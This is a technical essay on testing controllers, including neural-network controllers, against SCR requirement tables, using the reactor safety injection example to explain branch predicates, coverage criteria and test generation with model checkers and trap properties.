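# Testing learned controllers against tabular requirements: what branch coverage guarantees

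## Requirement tables, controllers and test suites

Requirements-based testing checks a program against a description of what it must do. Because the tests come from the description, a tester can write them before the program exists and can run the same tests on programs with completely different internals. Engineers use the method heavily for controllers, which read measurements from a machine or plant and set its pumps, valves and alarms in response. A controller's requirements are often written as tables. Each table entry describes one case of the required behaviour and yields a logical formula, its branch predicate, that is true exactly when the case applies. A model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach, can find a series of inputs that leads into the case. A set of tests has requirement-branch coverage if it makes every reachable branch predicate true at least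 once.

Engineers developed these techniques for programs that people write line by line. Neural networks now do some of the same control work, but their behaviour comes from training.

### The safety injection system

Much of this literature uses the same small example, a system that protects the core of a nuclear reactor by adding coolant when water pressure drops too far. Courtois and Parnas (1993), in *Documentation for safety critical software*, took the original from the safety equipment of a pressurised water reactor. Later authors reduced it to three inputs (water pressure, a Block switch and a Reset switch) and one output (coolant injection on or off). An operator turns Block on to stop injection when low pressure is not an emergency, such as during start-up, and turns Reset on to lift the block.

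Constance Heitmeyer, in *Formal Methods for Specifying, Validating, and Verifying Requirements* (2007), specifies the system with six variables. The controller reads three monitored variables from its environment (mWaterPres, mBlock and mReset) and sets one controlled variable, cSafetyInjection. The other two variables are auxiliary. The mode class mcPressure summarises what the pressure has done so far, and its value is always one of three modes, TooLow, Permitted or High. The term tOverridden is true or false and records whether an operator's block is in force. Three tables define the mode class, the term and the controlled variable.

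Mode transition table for mcPressure:

| Old mode | New mode | Event that causes the change |
|---|---|---|
| TooLow | Permitted | @T(mWaterPres ≥ Low) |
| Permitted | High | @T(mWaterPres ≥ Permit) |
| Permitted | TooLow | @T(mWaterPres < Low) |
| High | Permitted | @T(mWaterPres < Permit) |

Event table for tOverridden:

| Mode | Event | Event |
|---|---|---|
| High | Never | @F(mcPressure = High) |
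| TooLow, Permitted | @T(mBlock = On) WHEN mReset = Off | @T(mcPressure = High) OR @T(mReset = On) |
| **tOverridden′** | True | False |

Condition table for cSafetyInjection:

| Mode | Condition | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| High, Permitted | True | False |
| TooLow | tOverridden | NOT tOverridden |
| **cSafetyInjection** | Off | On |

In the last two tables, the reader finds the entry that holds in the row for the mode and takes the value at the foot of its column. In the condition table, a "True" entry always holds and a "False" entry never does, so injection is always off in High and Permitted. In TooLow, it is off when blocked and on otherwise. Gargantini and Riccobene rewrote the example in another notation in *ASM-based Testing* (2001), setting Low to 900 and Permit to 1,000. Pressure is a whole number from 0 to 2,000, in pounds per square inch.

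### Conditions and events

A condition is a statement about a single state of the system, such as "mWaterPres < Low". An event compares two successive states, the old one and the new one. The usual notation puts a prime on anything that refers to the new state, so that c is the condition before the step and c′ the same condition after it. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the definitions are:

- @T(c) means ¬c ∧ c′: the condition was false and has become true.
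- @F(c) means c ∧ ¬c′: the condition was true and has become false.
- @T(c) WHEN d means ¬c ∧ c′ ∧ d: c has become true, and d held in the old state.

The Block entry in the event table therefore expands to mBlock ≠ On ∧ mBlock′ = On ∧ mReset = Off. The event can occur only when the switch is turned to On, so holding it there has no further effect. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (1996), add the One-Input Assumption, under which exactly one monitored variable changes at each step. Block and Reset therefore cannot change in the same step, and for this entry it makes no difference whether d is read in the old state or the new.

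No row leads from TooLow straight to High, so a single jump in pressure from 850 to 1,100 takes the system only to Permitted. It then stays in Permitted for as long as the pressure remains at 1,000 or above, because @T(mWaterPres ≥ Permit) occurs only if the old pressure was below 1,000. The mode therefore depends on earlier pressures as well as the current one. Entering High clears any block, and no event in High can set one. So unless the system started out in High with a block in force, the event table's entry @F(mcPressure = High) assigns False to a variable that is already false when the system leaves High, and a program without that entry would behave identically.

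The system computes the mode from the pressure, then the term from the mode and switches, then the output from the mode and term. Each of these steps is a function defined by a table, so the entries in a row must not overlap, and in a condition table they must also cover every case. Event tables can leave cases out because Heitmeyer and colleagues let the variable keep its old value when no listed event occurs. This unwritten "no change" case is as much a part of the requirement as the written ones.

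### Where the notation came from

The notation belongs to a method called Software Cost Reduction (SCR). David Parnas, Kathryn Heninger and others at the US Naval Research Laboratory began developing it in the late 1970s to rebuild the flight program of the Navy's A-7 aircraft. The new program had to do exactly what the old one did, but nobody had an accurate account of what that was. Heninger (1980), in *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems*, reports that no single person could answer all the team's questions, and that the team could get some answers only by experimenting on the running system. They produced a 500-page requirements document for a program of about 12,000 assembler instructions.

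Industry has used the method, including for the safety-critical parts of Canada's Darlington nuclear plant. The requirements for the flight program of Lockheed's C-130J aircraft, written in a version of the method, fill more than 1,000 tables. Such tables are precise enough to check mechanically. Heitmeyer's *Software Cost Reduction* (2002) describes one such check of the A-7 tables, which found 17 missing cases and 57 ambiguous ones after two independent teams had already inspected the document.

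Heninger argued that a requirements document should specify only external behaviour. The A-7 team's document had to be equally valid for two quite different implementations, the old program and its replacement. An SCR table therefore places no demand on how a controller works inside, and any controller that produces the right outputs satisfies it, including a neural network.

### Test sequences, oracles and coverage

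The required output of the safety injection system depends on what has happened before, so a test has to be a sequence. In Gargantini and Riccobene's definition, a test sequence is a finite series of states that begins in a permitted starting state and follows the specification's rules at every step. A tester feeds the inputs from the sequence to the program and compares the program's outputs with the expected ones. A test suite is a finite set of such sequences. Here is one that follows from the three tables, if the system starts at pressure 14 with both switches off:

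| Step | Input change | Mode | tOverridden | Expected injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | TooLow | False | On |
| 1 | Block turns On | TooLow | True | Off |
| 2 | Pressure rises to 920 | Permitted | True | Off |
| 3 | Pressure falls to 880 | TooLow | True | Off |
| 4 | Reset turns On | TooLow | False | On |

If a programmer wrongly cleared the block at every change of mode, the program would still pass steps 0 to 2, because injection is off in Permitted whether or not the block is set. It would fail at step 3 by turning injection on. A tester who can read the program's internal variables could catch the mistake a step earlier, but one who sees only outputs needs to run the sequence through step 3.

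The last column comes from the specification, which serves here as the oracle, the means of deciding whether an observed output is correct. The oracle is often the part of testing that takes the most work. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automated oracle, a person has to judge every output, which holds back the automation of the rest of testing. A complete set of SCR tables removes that bottleneck because anyone can use it to compute the correct output for any input sequence.

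What the tables cannot settle by themselves is when to stop testing. For that, testers use a coverage criterion, a rule that takes a suite and declares it adequate or not. The oldest criteria refer to program code. Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. Branch coverage requires them to take every outcome of every decision at least once, and the two come apart wherever a decision has only one written outcome. Take this fragment:

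```
if reset_turned_on:
    overridden = False
```

A single run in which Reset turns on executes both lines and gives full statement coverage. Branch coverage also requires a run in which Reset does not turn on and the program skips the assignment. Requirement-branch coverage applies the same idea to the cases in the tables rather than the decisions in the code.

A coverage criterion has three uses, which are easily confused. A tester or a tool can use it to select tests, building a sequence for each case that no test has reached. The criterion can also measure an existing suite, and Gargantini and Riccobene allow the result to be a number between 0 and 1 when full coverage is unattainable. It can also support the claim that a program which passes an adequate suite probably, or even certainly, meets its requirements. Whalen, Rajan and colleagues note that testers who derive tests from requirements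 commonly judge those tests by their coverage of the source code or of a software model. They propose measuring coverage of the requirements directly, which makes the measure independent of any implementation.

Selecting tests and measuring coverage require only the tables and the tests. The claim about the implementation needs a further premise, because a test suite only samples the possible executions. The three inputs of the safety injection system have 2,001 × 2 × 2 = 8,004 combinations of values, which can form sequences of any length. The test generator that Heitmeyer describes sorts the possible executions into equivalence classes and builds one or more tests for each class. A single test can represent its class only if the program treats every execution in the class alike. A controller that injected coolant correctly at every pressure below 900 except 437 would pass a test at 880.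 Such a fault is of little concern in handwritten code, because a programmer would have to add a special case to produce it.

### Learned controllers

A learned controller gets its input-output behaviour from being fitted to data or reward. Designers of industrial control systems traditionally write the control law themselves, for example as a lookup table or a set of equations. In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) contrast this with controllers that learn the law by interacting with the process they control, and note that engineers have tried neural networks in process control for two decades.

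The two main forms of training are imitation and reinforcement learning. In imitation, a kind of supervised learning, engineers collect examples of situations paired with the right action, perhaps from a human operator or an existing controller. An algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output on each example with the recorded action and adjusts the network's numerical parameters to reduce the difference. In reinforcement learning, the controller acts on the plant, or more safely on a simulation of it, and receives a numerical reward instead of a recorded action to match. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. For safety injection, a designer might subtract points for every moment of low pressure without coolant, and a few points for injecting unnecessarily.

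The parameters belong to neurons, simple units arranged in layers. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the widely used rectified linear unit, or ReLU, that function replaces negative sums with zero:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A ReLU neuron that depends only on the pressure p, with weight −1 and bias 900, computes max(0, 900 − p). It outputs 20 at a pressure of 880 and zero at 900 or above. A network can therefore represent the threshold Low, but training won't necessarily put the threshold at 900. It could put it at 897, or spread it over a dozen neurons that also respond to the switches.

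In a feedforward network, signals run one way from input to output, so the output depends only on the current input. At step 3 of the test sequence above, the pressure is 880, Block is On, Reset is Off, and injection must be off because of the block. If the operator instead turns Block on while the mode is High, where it has no effect, and the pressure then falls to 950 and then to 880, the three readings are the same. But no block is in force, so injection must be on. A feedforward network that receives only these readings gives the same output in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Adding a fixed number of past readings does not solve the problem, because a block can last longer than any fixed window.

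A recurrent network can keep the missing information. It feeds the result of one step back in at the next, in the simplest form through

hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ holds the current readings, hₜ is the network's internal state, W and U are tables of weights, b holds the biases, and f is a function such as ReLU applied to each entry. The state h has to do the work that the mode and tOverridden do in the tables, but it is a list of numbers without names, and training alone determines what they stand for. If engineers train the network before deployment and then fix the weights, as Zhang and Li explain, it behaves deterministically, and a test result today still holds tomorrow. A network that goes on learning in operation offers no such assurance.

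The designer may well have used the tables in training, for example by running them on thousands of simulated pressure histories and training the network to imitate the outputs. Even then, the training algorithm only reduces error on those examples. It doesn't reserve part of the network for each table entry. A programmer who works from the tables will probably write roughly one decision per case, which gives a tester some reason to trust one test per case. The tests for a learned controller still come from the tables, but the network's structure does not. If the network passes a suite that reaches every branch, what does that imply about untested inputs?

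## How a table is turned into branch predicates

What a complete suite implies about untested inputs depends first on what counts as a branch. A tester gets from a table to its branches in three steps:

1. Read the table as a function with a separate value for each case.
2. Write the branch predicate of each case.
3. If the table lists events, add a predicate for the unwritten no-change case.

Under these steps, a case can be one table entry, several entries that give the same value, or only part of an entry. How finely the tester divides the table determines how many tests the suite needs and which faults can go undetected.

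### The mode table

Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer (1997), in *Verifying SCR Requirements Specifications Using State Exploration*, carry out the first step for the safety injection system. They write the new mode as a function of the old mode and the old and new pressure, here p and p′. With 900 and 1,000 in place of Low and Permit, the function is:

- TooLow, if mcPressure = Permitted ∧ p ≥ 900 ∧ p′ < 900
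- High, if mcPressure = Permitted ∧ p < 1000 ∧ p′ ≥ 1000
- Permitted, if (mcPressure = TooLow ∧ p < 900 ∧ p′ ≥ 900) ∨ (mcPressure = High ∧ p ≥ 1000 ∧ p′ < 1000)
- the old mode otherwise

This version has one case for each value. The two ways into Permitted, from below and from above, share a case, so a suite could reach every case and still leave one of them out. Taking one predicate per row of the table avoids this:

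| Branch | Predicate | New mode |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | mcPressure = TooLow ∧ p < 900 ∧ p′ ≥ 900 | Permitted |
| M2 | mcPressure = Permitted ∧ p < 1000 ∧ p′ ≥ 1000 | High |
| M3 | mcPressure = Permitted ∧ p ≥ 900 ∧ p′ < 900 | TooLow |
| M4 | mcPressure = High ∧ p ≥ 1000 ∧ p′ < 1000 | Permitted |
| M5 | ¬M1 ∧ ¬M2 ∧ ¬M3 ∧ ¬M4 | unchanged |

The table has five branches if a single branch, M5, covers every step that leaves the mode unchanged. Turning Block on at a pressure of 14 is then enough to cover M5, and no test has to show that the system stays in Permitted or High when it should. A tester can instead split M5 into one no-change branch per mode, which makes seven branches. The suite must then contain a step that begins and ends in Permitted, and another that begins and ends in High. The Permitted step might catch a program that switches to TooLow at any drop in pressure, even from 950 to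 940, and so injects coolant for no reason. It would miss this fault if the pressure rose from 940 to 950 instead, which covers the same branch.

### The override and injection tables

The event table for tOverridden has four entries. The entry "Never" gives no usable branch, since no step can satisfy it. The other three entries and the no-change case give:

| Branch | Predicate | tOverridden′ |
|---|---|---|
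| O1 | mcPressure = High ∧ mcPressure′ ≠ High | False |
| O2 | mcPressure ≠ High ∧ mBlock = Off ∧ mBlock′ = On ∧ mReset = Off | True |
| O3 | mcPressure ≠ High ∧ (mcPressure′ = High ∨ (mReset = Off ∧ mReset′ = On)) | False |
| O4 | ¬O1 ∧ ¬O2 ∧ ¬O3 | unchanged |

O3 joins two events with an OR. A suite can cover it by letting the pressure rise into High without anyone touching Reset, and a program that ignored the Reset switch would pass. Splitting O3 at the OR produces two branches:

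- O3a: mcPressure ≠ High ∧ mcPressure′ = High
- O3b: mcPressure ≠ High ∧ mReset = Off ∧ mReset′ = On

A suite that covers O3b has to turn Reset on while the system is in TooLow or Permitted.

The condition mcPressure ≠ High contains another OR, because this row of the table covers two modes, TooLow and Permitted. When Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer translate the term for a model checker, they also split the switch events by mode and get six cases: Block turned on in TooLow, Block turned on in Permitted, the same two for Reset, entry into High, and exit from High. The split by mode matters for a program that accepts a block only in TooLow. Such a program passes a test of O2 at a pressure of 14, but it fails if the operator turns Block on at 920 and the pressure then drops to 880, where injection should stay off. Finer splitting also produces predicates that no run can satisfy. For example, O3a can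 never apply in TooLow, because no row of the mode table leads from TooLow to High.

The condition table for cSafetyInjection refers to a single state, so its predicates need no primes:

| Branch | Predicate | cSafetyInjection |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | mcPressure = High ∨ mcPressure = Permitted | Off |
| I2 | mcPressure = TooLow ∧ tOverridden | Off |
| I3 | mcPressure = TooLow ∧ ¬tOverridden | On |

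The "False" entry adds no branch, and a condition table doesn't have a no-change case. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer again group by value, which puts I1 and I2 into one case for Off. A test at 920 covers that case, so the suite doesn't need a test showing that a block works.

The tables produce 12 branches, one for each usable entry and one no-change branch for each of the first two tables. The earlier test sequence (Block on at 14, a rise to 920, a fall to 880, Reset on) covers nine of them. Three more pressure changes, to 920, 1,010 and 990, cover the remaining branches, M2, O1 and M4, so seven input changes are enough to reach every branch.

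### Disjointness and Coverage

Two checks on the tables make sure that the branches of each table form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true at every step. For condition tables, Degiovanni, Ponzio and colleagues, in *Abstraction based Automated Test Generation from Formal Tabular Requirements Specifications*, state the checks row by row. If a row contains the conditions c₁ to cₖ:

- Disjointness: cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is false for every pair of different conditions.
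- Coverage: c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₖ is true.

Coverage, with a capital C, is a property of a table and does not depend on which branches a test suite reaches. The TooLow row of the injection table passes both checks because tOverridden and NOT tOverridden are never both true, and one of them is always true.

The override table passes Disjointness only because of the One-Input Assumption. If the operator could turn on Block and Reset in the same step, in TooLow and with both previously off, O2 and O3 would both be true, and tOverridden would have to become True and False at once. In Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer's translation, the model checker may make either assignment when two guards hold, so the test's expected output would be arbitrary and a sensible program could fail it. Gargantini and Riccobene construct a similar clash from two rules, one that clears the override while Reset is on and one that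 sets it while Block is on. Their actual specification avoids the clash by letting the second rule act only when Reset is off.

A failure of Coverage is harder to notice in testing. Suppose the last entry of the injection table were "NOT tOverridden AND mReset = Off". No entry would apply at low pressure with no block in force and Reset on, so the oracle would have no expected output for that state. No branch of the table would be true there either, so a suite could cover every branch without testing that state. A program that left injection off there would pass that suite.

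Event tables cannot fail Coverage in this way, because the no-change case covers everything that the listed events do not. But if the author had forgotten the entry @T(mReset = On), the table would still pass both checks, and the expected result of a test that turned Reset on would be that the block stays in force.

*SCR* (Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues) describes a project at Rockwell-Collins that exposed 24 errors in the requirements of a flight guidance system. Engineers found a third of them while writing the specification, a third by running the consistency checker and the rest by simulating the system. The checker is fast because it analyses the formulas without exploring which states the system can reach.

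A table can pass both checks and still have two readings. In Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer's version of the override table, a single row covers both TooLow and Permitted, and it clears the block at @T(Inmode), the event of entering the row's mode. In their function, the block ends whenever the system enters either mode, even from the other. In the guarded assignments they derive for the model checker, it ends only when the system enters one of the two modes from High. In the test sequence above, the rise to 920 clears the block under the first reading, so injection must come on at 880, whereas under the second it must stay off. Heitmeyer's later table puts @F(mcPressure = High) in a row of its own, which confirms the second reading. A suite built from the first reading would have rejected a program that follows the later table.

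### Branches over numbers

The predicates only compare pressure with 900 and 1,000, so each branch groups many values together. The condition "pressure at least Low" is true at 1,101 of the 2,001 possible pressures. M1 compares two successive pressures, and 900 × 1,101 = 990,900 pairs satisfy it. Testing any one of these pairs covers the branch. This is also true in the model Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer suggest, where the pressure changes by at most 10 per step and only 55 pairs satisfy M1, from 890 → 900 up to 899 → 909.

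A test at an arbitrary pair can easily miss an error at the threshold. A program that compares with > instead of ≥ decides differently only when the new pressure is exactly 900. A network that puts the threshold at 897 handles a rise from 880 to 920 correctly and is wrong only for new pressures from 897 to 899. To catch either fault reliably, a tester has to add boundary values, which branch coverage alone does not require.

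The three tables depend on the pressure only through the band it lies in (below 900, from 900 to 999, or 1,000 and above). A model checker could therefore use the same grouping and work with three pressure values instead of 2,001, which would reduce the input combinations from 8,004 to 12. Heitmeyer reports a reduction of this kind for a military weapons control panel, where her group cut the specification from 258 variables to 55 and replaced several real-valued variables with discrete ones. Degiovanni and colleagues observe that numeric ranges in tabular specifications are often too large for model checkers to handle directly.

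The model's assumptions about the pressure also affect which situations a branch contains. Without a limit on the change per step, the pressure could fall from 1,100 to 850 in one step. That step satisfies M4, so the system enters Permitted. M3 then cannot apply, because the old pressure is already below 900, and injection stays off for as long as the pressure remains below 900. With steps of at most 10, the pressure always passes through the middle band, so this cannot happen. Gargantini and Riccobene's version tests the pressure itself instead of its change and would move on to TooLow one step later. A suite can cover M4 with a fall from 1,010 to 990, which does not reveal the difference between these specifications. Whether the difference matters in a real plant depends on how fast the pressure can fall between two readings.

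### Coverage criteria for rules

Gargantini and Riccobene use Abstract State Machines, a notation in which a specification is a set of rules. Each rule has a guard, which is a condition, and one or more updates, which assign new values to variables. At every step, all rules whose guards are true fire together. In the variable names used above, one of their nine rules for the safety injection system has the guard mWaterPres ≥ Permit ∧ mcPressure = Permitted and sets mcPressure to High and tOverridden to False.

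They define several criteria, each as a set of predicates that a suite has to make true. Here gᵢ is the guard of rule i, and its j-th update assigns the value tᵢⱼ to the variable fᵢⱼ:

| Criterion | Predicates | Number for the nine rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rule coverage | gᵢ and ¬gᵢ, for every rule | 18 |
| Rule update coverage | gᵢ ∧ fᵢⱼ ≠ tᵢⱼ, for every update | 11 |
| n-parallel rule coverage | the conjunction of n guards, for every set of n rules | 36 if n = 2 |

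Rule coverage comes closest to requirement-branch coverage. Gargantini and Riccobene include the negated guards to test what the system does when it does not take a decision. But ¬gᵢ is a weak condition, since any step on which a different rule fires can satisfy it. For M1 to M4, the pressure sequence 14, 920, 1,010, 990, 880 makes each predicate true on one step and false on the others. That run satisfies rule coverage but never covers the no-change branch M5, because the mode changes at every step. M5 requires all four predicates to be false on the same step.

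Rule update coverage requires each update to change its variable's value, so the variable must hold a different value beforehand. The seven input changes that covered all 12 branches do not meet this requirement, because they end the block with Reset before the pressure rises into High, leaving no block to clear on entry. A program that never cleared a block on entering or leaving High would still pass those tests. With that program in service, an operator might block injection during start-up, let the pressure rise to normal and forget about the switch. If the pressure later collapsed, the block would still be in force and no coolant would flow. For O3a, the criterion requires the predicate O3a ∧ tOverridden, which forces a test to enter High with a block in force. The tester must still continue the test down to low pressure to see the result in the output.

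The corresponding predicate for O1, O1 ∧ tOverridden, cannot be satisfied from the usual start because no block remains in High. A test suite can therefore miss full rule update coverage even if the tester has made no mistake.

Parallel rule coverage tests how rules interact. It matters more for Gargantini and Riccobene than it would for SCR tables, because their model lets several inputs change in one step. A pair of rules may be impossible to fire together, and they count such pairs as covered. For m rules, their measure of adequacy is

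(sets covered + sets that can never fire together) / C(m, n)

where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n rules from m. The strong form of the criterion requires coverage for every size from 1 to n. For the safety injection system they tried seven pairs, of which four produced tests and three turned out to be impossible. (Their results give 72 as the total for pairs, twice the 36 of the formula, which is the number if the order within a pair counts.) A test for two rules that fire together can expose contradictory updates, such as the clash between Block and Reset. In an SCR table that has passed Disjointness, no two entries of a row can clash in this way. Gargantini and Riccobene also adapt MC/DC, a stronger criterion that examines the conditions inside each guard.

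### Requirements Tables in Simulink

Engineers can now write such tables in Simulink, the MathWorks tool in which many companies design controllers. MathWorks released its Requirements Table block in 2022. Formica, George and colleagues (2025), in *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables*, who use the tables to guide a search for failing tests, give the form of a row as

pre [d] ⇒ post

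If a row's precondition has held for the duration d, its postcondition must hold. The duration is optional. For example, one row for a steam condenser requires a steam temperature above 79.3 once the steam flow has been at least 4 for five seconds. A row can also contain an action, which assigns a value to an output.

The operator prev returns a variable's value at the previous time step, so an author can write @T(mWaterPres ≥ Low) as prev(p) < 900 & p >= 900. The no-change case needs more care than in SCR because, as Formica and colleagues explain, the simulation stops with an error if at any moment no action gives an output a value. An author who moved the mode table into this notation would therefore have to write its no-change case as an explicit row.

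Several preconditions may hold at once, and the system must then satisfy all the corresponding postconditions. A postcondition can be a range, such as a steam pressure between 87 and 87.5, so one output may satisfy several postconditions. Overlapping preconditions cause a contradiction only if no output can satisfy all their postconditions. The preconditions therefore do not have to form a partition, and one test step can cover several of them.

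MathWorks' *Use Specification Models for Requirements-Based Testing* uses an aircraft autopilot as its example. The specification model contains two tables. The first determines the autopilot's mode from two switches, and the second determines the commands from the mode and other inputs, much as the injection table uses mcPressure. The second table also records assumptions about the inputs, for instance that the roll angle is between −180 and 180 degrees. Automatic analysis of this table finds a missing requirement, which the engineer adds before generating any tests. Simulink Design Verifier then turns the requirements into test objectives and generates tests that meet them. The engineer runs these tests on the design model, a separate model of the controller.

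The design model computes the aileron command as a number, while the specification model gives only a category, either "zero" or "all". A short function compares the two. It requires the number to be 0 for "zero" and accepts any number for "all", so a test that reaches an "all" case cannot fail because of a wrong aileron command.

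## How a model checker's counterexamples become tests

A branch predicate describes a step that some test must contain. To cover the branch, a tester must find inputs that lead to that step from a permitted starting state. For M1, the branch that takes the safety injection system out of TooLow, a tester can easily find these inputs by reading the mode table. A model checker automates the search for specifications with hundreds of interdependent variables, where searching by hand is slow and a tester who finds nothing does not know whether the step is impossible or just hard to reach.

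The checker needs a model and a property. The model is a state machine, given by its variables, their starting values and the rules by which they change. The property is a statement in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. Black, Ammann and Ding (2002), in *Model Checkers in Software Testing*, explain that the checker in effect visits every state the model can reach and decides whether the property holds. Two forms of property matter here:

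- AG p: p holds in every state on every path.
- EF p: on at least one path, p holds at some point.

If an AG property is false, the checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of states that begins in a starting state and ends in one where p fails. Hardware engineers, the first users of model checkers, hope that the property holds and treat a counterexample as a bug report. For test generation, the tester instead supplies a property that ought to be false. To reach a branch b, the property is

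AG(¬b)

or "b is never true". This is a trap property. If the model can reach b, the checker refutes the property with a sequence that leads there. Each state in the sequence contains the inputs and also the outputs that follow from the specification, so the sequence is a complete test with its expected results. Giving the checker EF b would not work, because when that property is true there is nothing to refute, and the checker returns no sequence.

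Gargantini and Heitmeyer (1999) applied the idea to the branches of SCR tables. They tried it on four specifications, including a sizable part of a contractor's specification for a real system.

### The generation loop

One run of the checker yields one test, but a test usually passes through several branches on its way to its target. The procedure takes advantage of this:

1. List the branch predicates and mark all of them as open.
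2. Pick an open branch b and run the checker on AG(¬b).
3. If the checker returns a counterexample, store it as a test. Mark b as covered, along with every other open branch that is true somewhere in the sequence.
4. If the checker proves the trap property, mark b as infeasible. If it runs out of time or memory, mark b as unresolved.
5. Return to step 2 until no branch is open.
6. Drop every test whose branches the remaining tests also cover.

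Gargantini and Riccobene built a tool that works this way, although it looks for redundant tests after each new one instead of at the end. Their published run for the safety injection system starts with the rule for leaving TooLow. In the variable names used above, its trap property is

AG ¬(mWaterPres ≥ Low ∧ mcPressure = TooLow)

The checker, SMV, refutes it with a counterexample of 89 states. After the first state, the output lists only the variables that have changed:

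| State | Values |
|---|---|
| 1 | pressure 14, Block Off, Reset On, mode TooLow, tOverridden False, injection On |
| 2 | pressure 24, Block On, Reset Off |
| 3 to 88 | pressure climbs |
| 89 | pressure 902, tOverridden False |

The pressure rises by 888 in 88 steps, or about 10 per step. The model evidently limits how far the pressure can move in one step, because SMV's search favours short counterexamples and two states would be enough without a limit.

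The switch changes are unrelated to the goal, but they make the test more useful. Turning Block on while Reset is off puts a block in force in state 3, and the last line of the table shows that the block has ended by state 89. This one sequence therefore satisfies 14 of the 18 predicates for rule coverage: the guards of the five rules that can fire in TooLow, and the negations of all nine guards. The other four guards require a different mode.

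The sequence also stops too early, at state 89, where the guard is true but the mode is still TooLow. The new mode appears in state 90, and injection responds in state 91. A program that could never leave TooLow would therefore pass the unmodified test. To catch that program, the tester has to hold the inputs for two more steps. The SCR predicate M1 avoids this problem because it refers to both the old and the new pressure, so its counterexample has to include the state in which the mode changes.

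For the whole example, Gargantini and Riccobene report these counts:

| Criterion | Predicates tried | Tests generated | Tests kept | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule coverage | 18 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Rule update coverage | 11 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pairs of rules | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| MC/DC | 38 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 14 | 9 | 3 |

Marking the other predicates that each test covers saved most of the work. Fourteen tests and three proofs of infeasibility settled all 74 predicates. The nine remaining tests still repeat one another, because each starts at pressure 14 and any test that reaches High must first raise the pressure to 1,000.

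### Tests, proofs and missing answers

Each run of the checker returns a test, a proof or no answer. A test covers the branch, which shows that it is reachable. A proof shows that no run of the model can make the branch true, so the tester can leave it out of the coverage count. If the checker returns no answer, the branch may be infeasible, or a test may exist that the checker could not find.

Suppose that a table has N branches, of which c are covered, i are infeasible and u are unresolved, so that N = c + i + u. The suite's coverage of the reachable branches then lies between

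c / (c + u) and 1

depending on how many of the unresolved branches are reachable. With 90 branches covered, 4 infeasible and 6 unresolved, coverage is at least 90/96, or about 94 percent. Only if u = 0 can the tester claim full requirement-branch coverage. Gargantini and Riccobene had no unresolved predicates for the safety injection system. They point out that the general problem of finding a test for a given predicate is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance. For a model with finitely many states, a checker with enough time and memory would always reach an answer, so there the obstacle is cost.

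A branch is infeasible if its predicate contradicts itself, as in all three infeasible pairs in the table. One of them requires the mode to be High and TooLow at once. A branch is also infeasible if its predicate is consistent but true only in states that the model never reaches. For example, O1 ∧ tOverridden requires a block to be in force as the system leaves High, and no reachable state satisfies this if the system starts in TooLow.

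The second kind of proof depends on the model's assumptions. If the model lets the pressure change only in small steps, the suite will contain no test for a sudden fall from 1,100 to 850, although a faulty sensor could produce those two readings.

An infeasible branch may also point to a mistake in the specification. Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Coverage Based Test-Case Generation using Model Checkers*, consider tests for every combination of the conditions in a guard, and say that unsatisfiable combinations typically come from an error in the definition of the transition. In the safety injection tables, however, splitting O3a by mode produces an infeasible branch for TooLow even though the table has no error.

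### State explosion and abstraction

When a model checker fails to give an answer, it is usually because the model has too many states. The safety injection system has 8,004 combinations of inputs. With three modes and two values of tOverridden, that makes at most 48,024 states, since these variables determine the output. Adding a second pressure sensor with the same range would raise the maximum to about 96 million. Researchers call this growth "state explosion". *Generating Efficient Test Sets with a Model Checker* (Hamon, de Moura and Rushby, 2004) mentions an aircraft altitude switch that reads three altimeters, each from 0 to 40,000 feet, which gives 64 trillion combinations of readings.

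The usual remedy is abstraction, which replaces the model with a smaller one that behaves the same way with respect to the property. The main example from the work on SCR is a weapons control panel whose specification shrank from 258 variables to 55. Many of the variables were real numbers, so the original state space was infinite. Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues (1998), in *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications*, reduced it with two automatic methods. One removes every variable irrelevant to the property, and the other replaces a variable with a large range with one that takes only a few values.

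Both methods work on the trap property for M1. The mode depends only on the pressure, so we can remove the two switches, tOverridden, and the output, which leaves 2,001 × 3 = 6,003 states. Replacing the pressure with its three bands reduces that to nine.

Heitmeyer and colleagues build a reduced model for each property and show that their reductions are sound, meaning that a property that holds in the reduced model also holds in the original. A proof of infeasibility in the reduced model therefore applies to the original too. The reductions are also complete, meaning that a property that holds in the original holds in the reduced model, but only under certain restrictions. Otherwise, a counterexample in the reduced model may not match any run of the original. When the group checked safety properties of the weapons panel, the model checker Spin found an apparent violation of one. They replayed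 the scenario in a simulator of the full specification and confirmed that the defect was real. The project took slightly more than one person-week, including the time spent translating the contractor's document into tables.

Before running a counterexample from a reduced model, the tester must also turn its abstract values back into concrete ones, as Rayadurgam and Heimdahl note. For M1, the nine-state model gives a sequence of two states, with the pressure first below 900 and then between 900 and 999. The tester could choose 14 and 920, but if the plant's pressure moves by only about 10 per step, the tester must add all the intermediate values. The reduced model also lacks the injection output, so to get the expected results, the tester must choose settings for the switches and run the inputs through the full tables.

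### How the type of checker affects test length

Model checkers differ in how they search, and this affects both which tests they can find and how long those tests are.

An explicit-state checker examines states one at a time. In depth-first order, it follows one path as far as possible before trying another, which saves memory but often finds a needlessly long route to the goal. In breadth-first order, it examines all states one step from the start, then all states two steps away, and so on. This finds the shortest route but needs more memory. A symbolic checker handles sets of states at once by encoding them as binary decision diagrams, a compact representation of logical formulas. A bounded checker looks only for runs of at most k steps. It encodes the search as one large logical formula and passes it to a solver.

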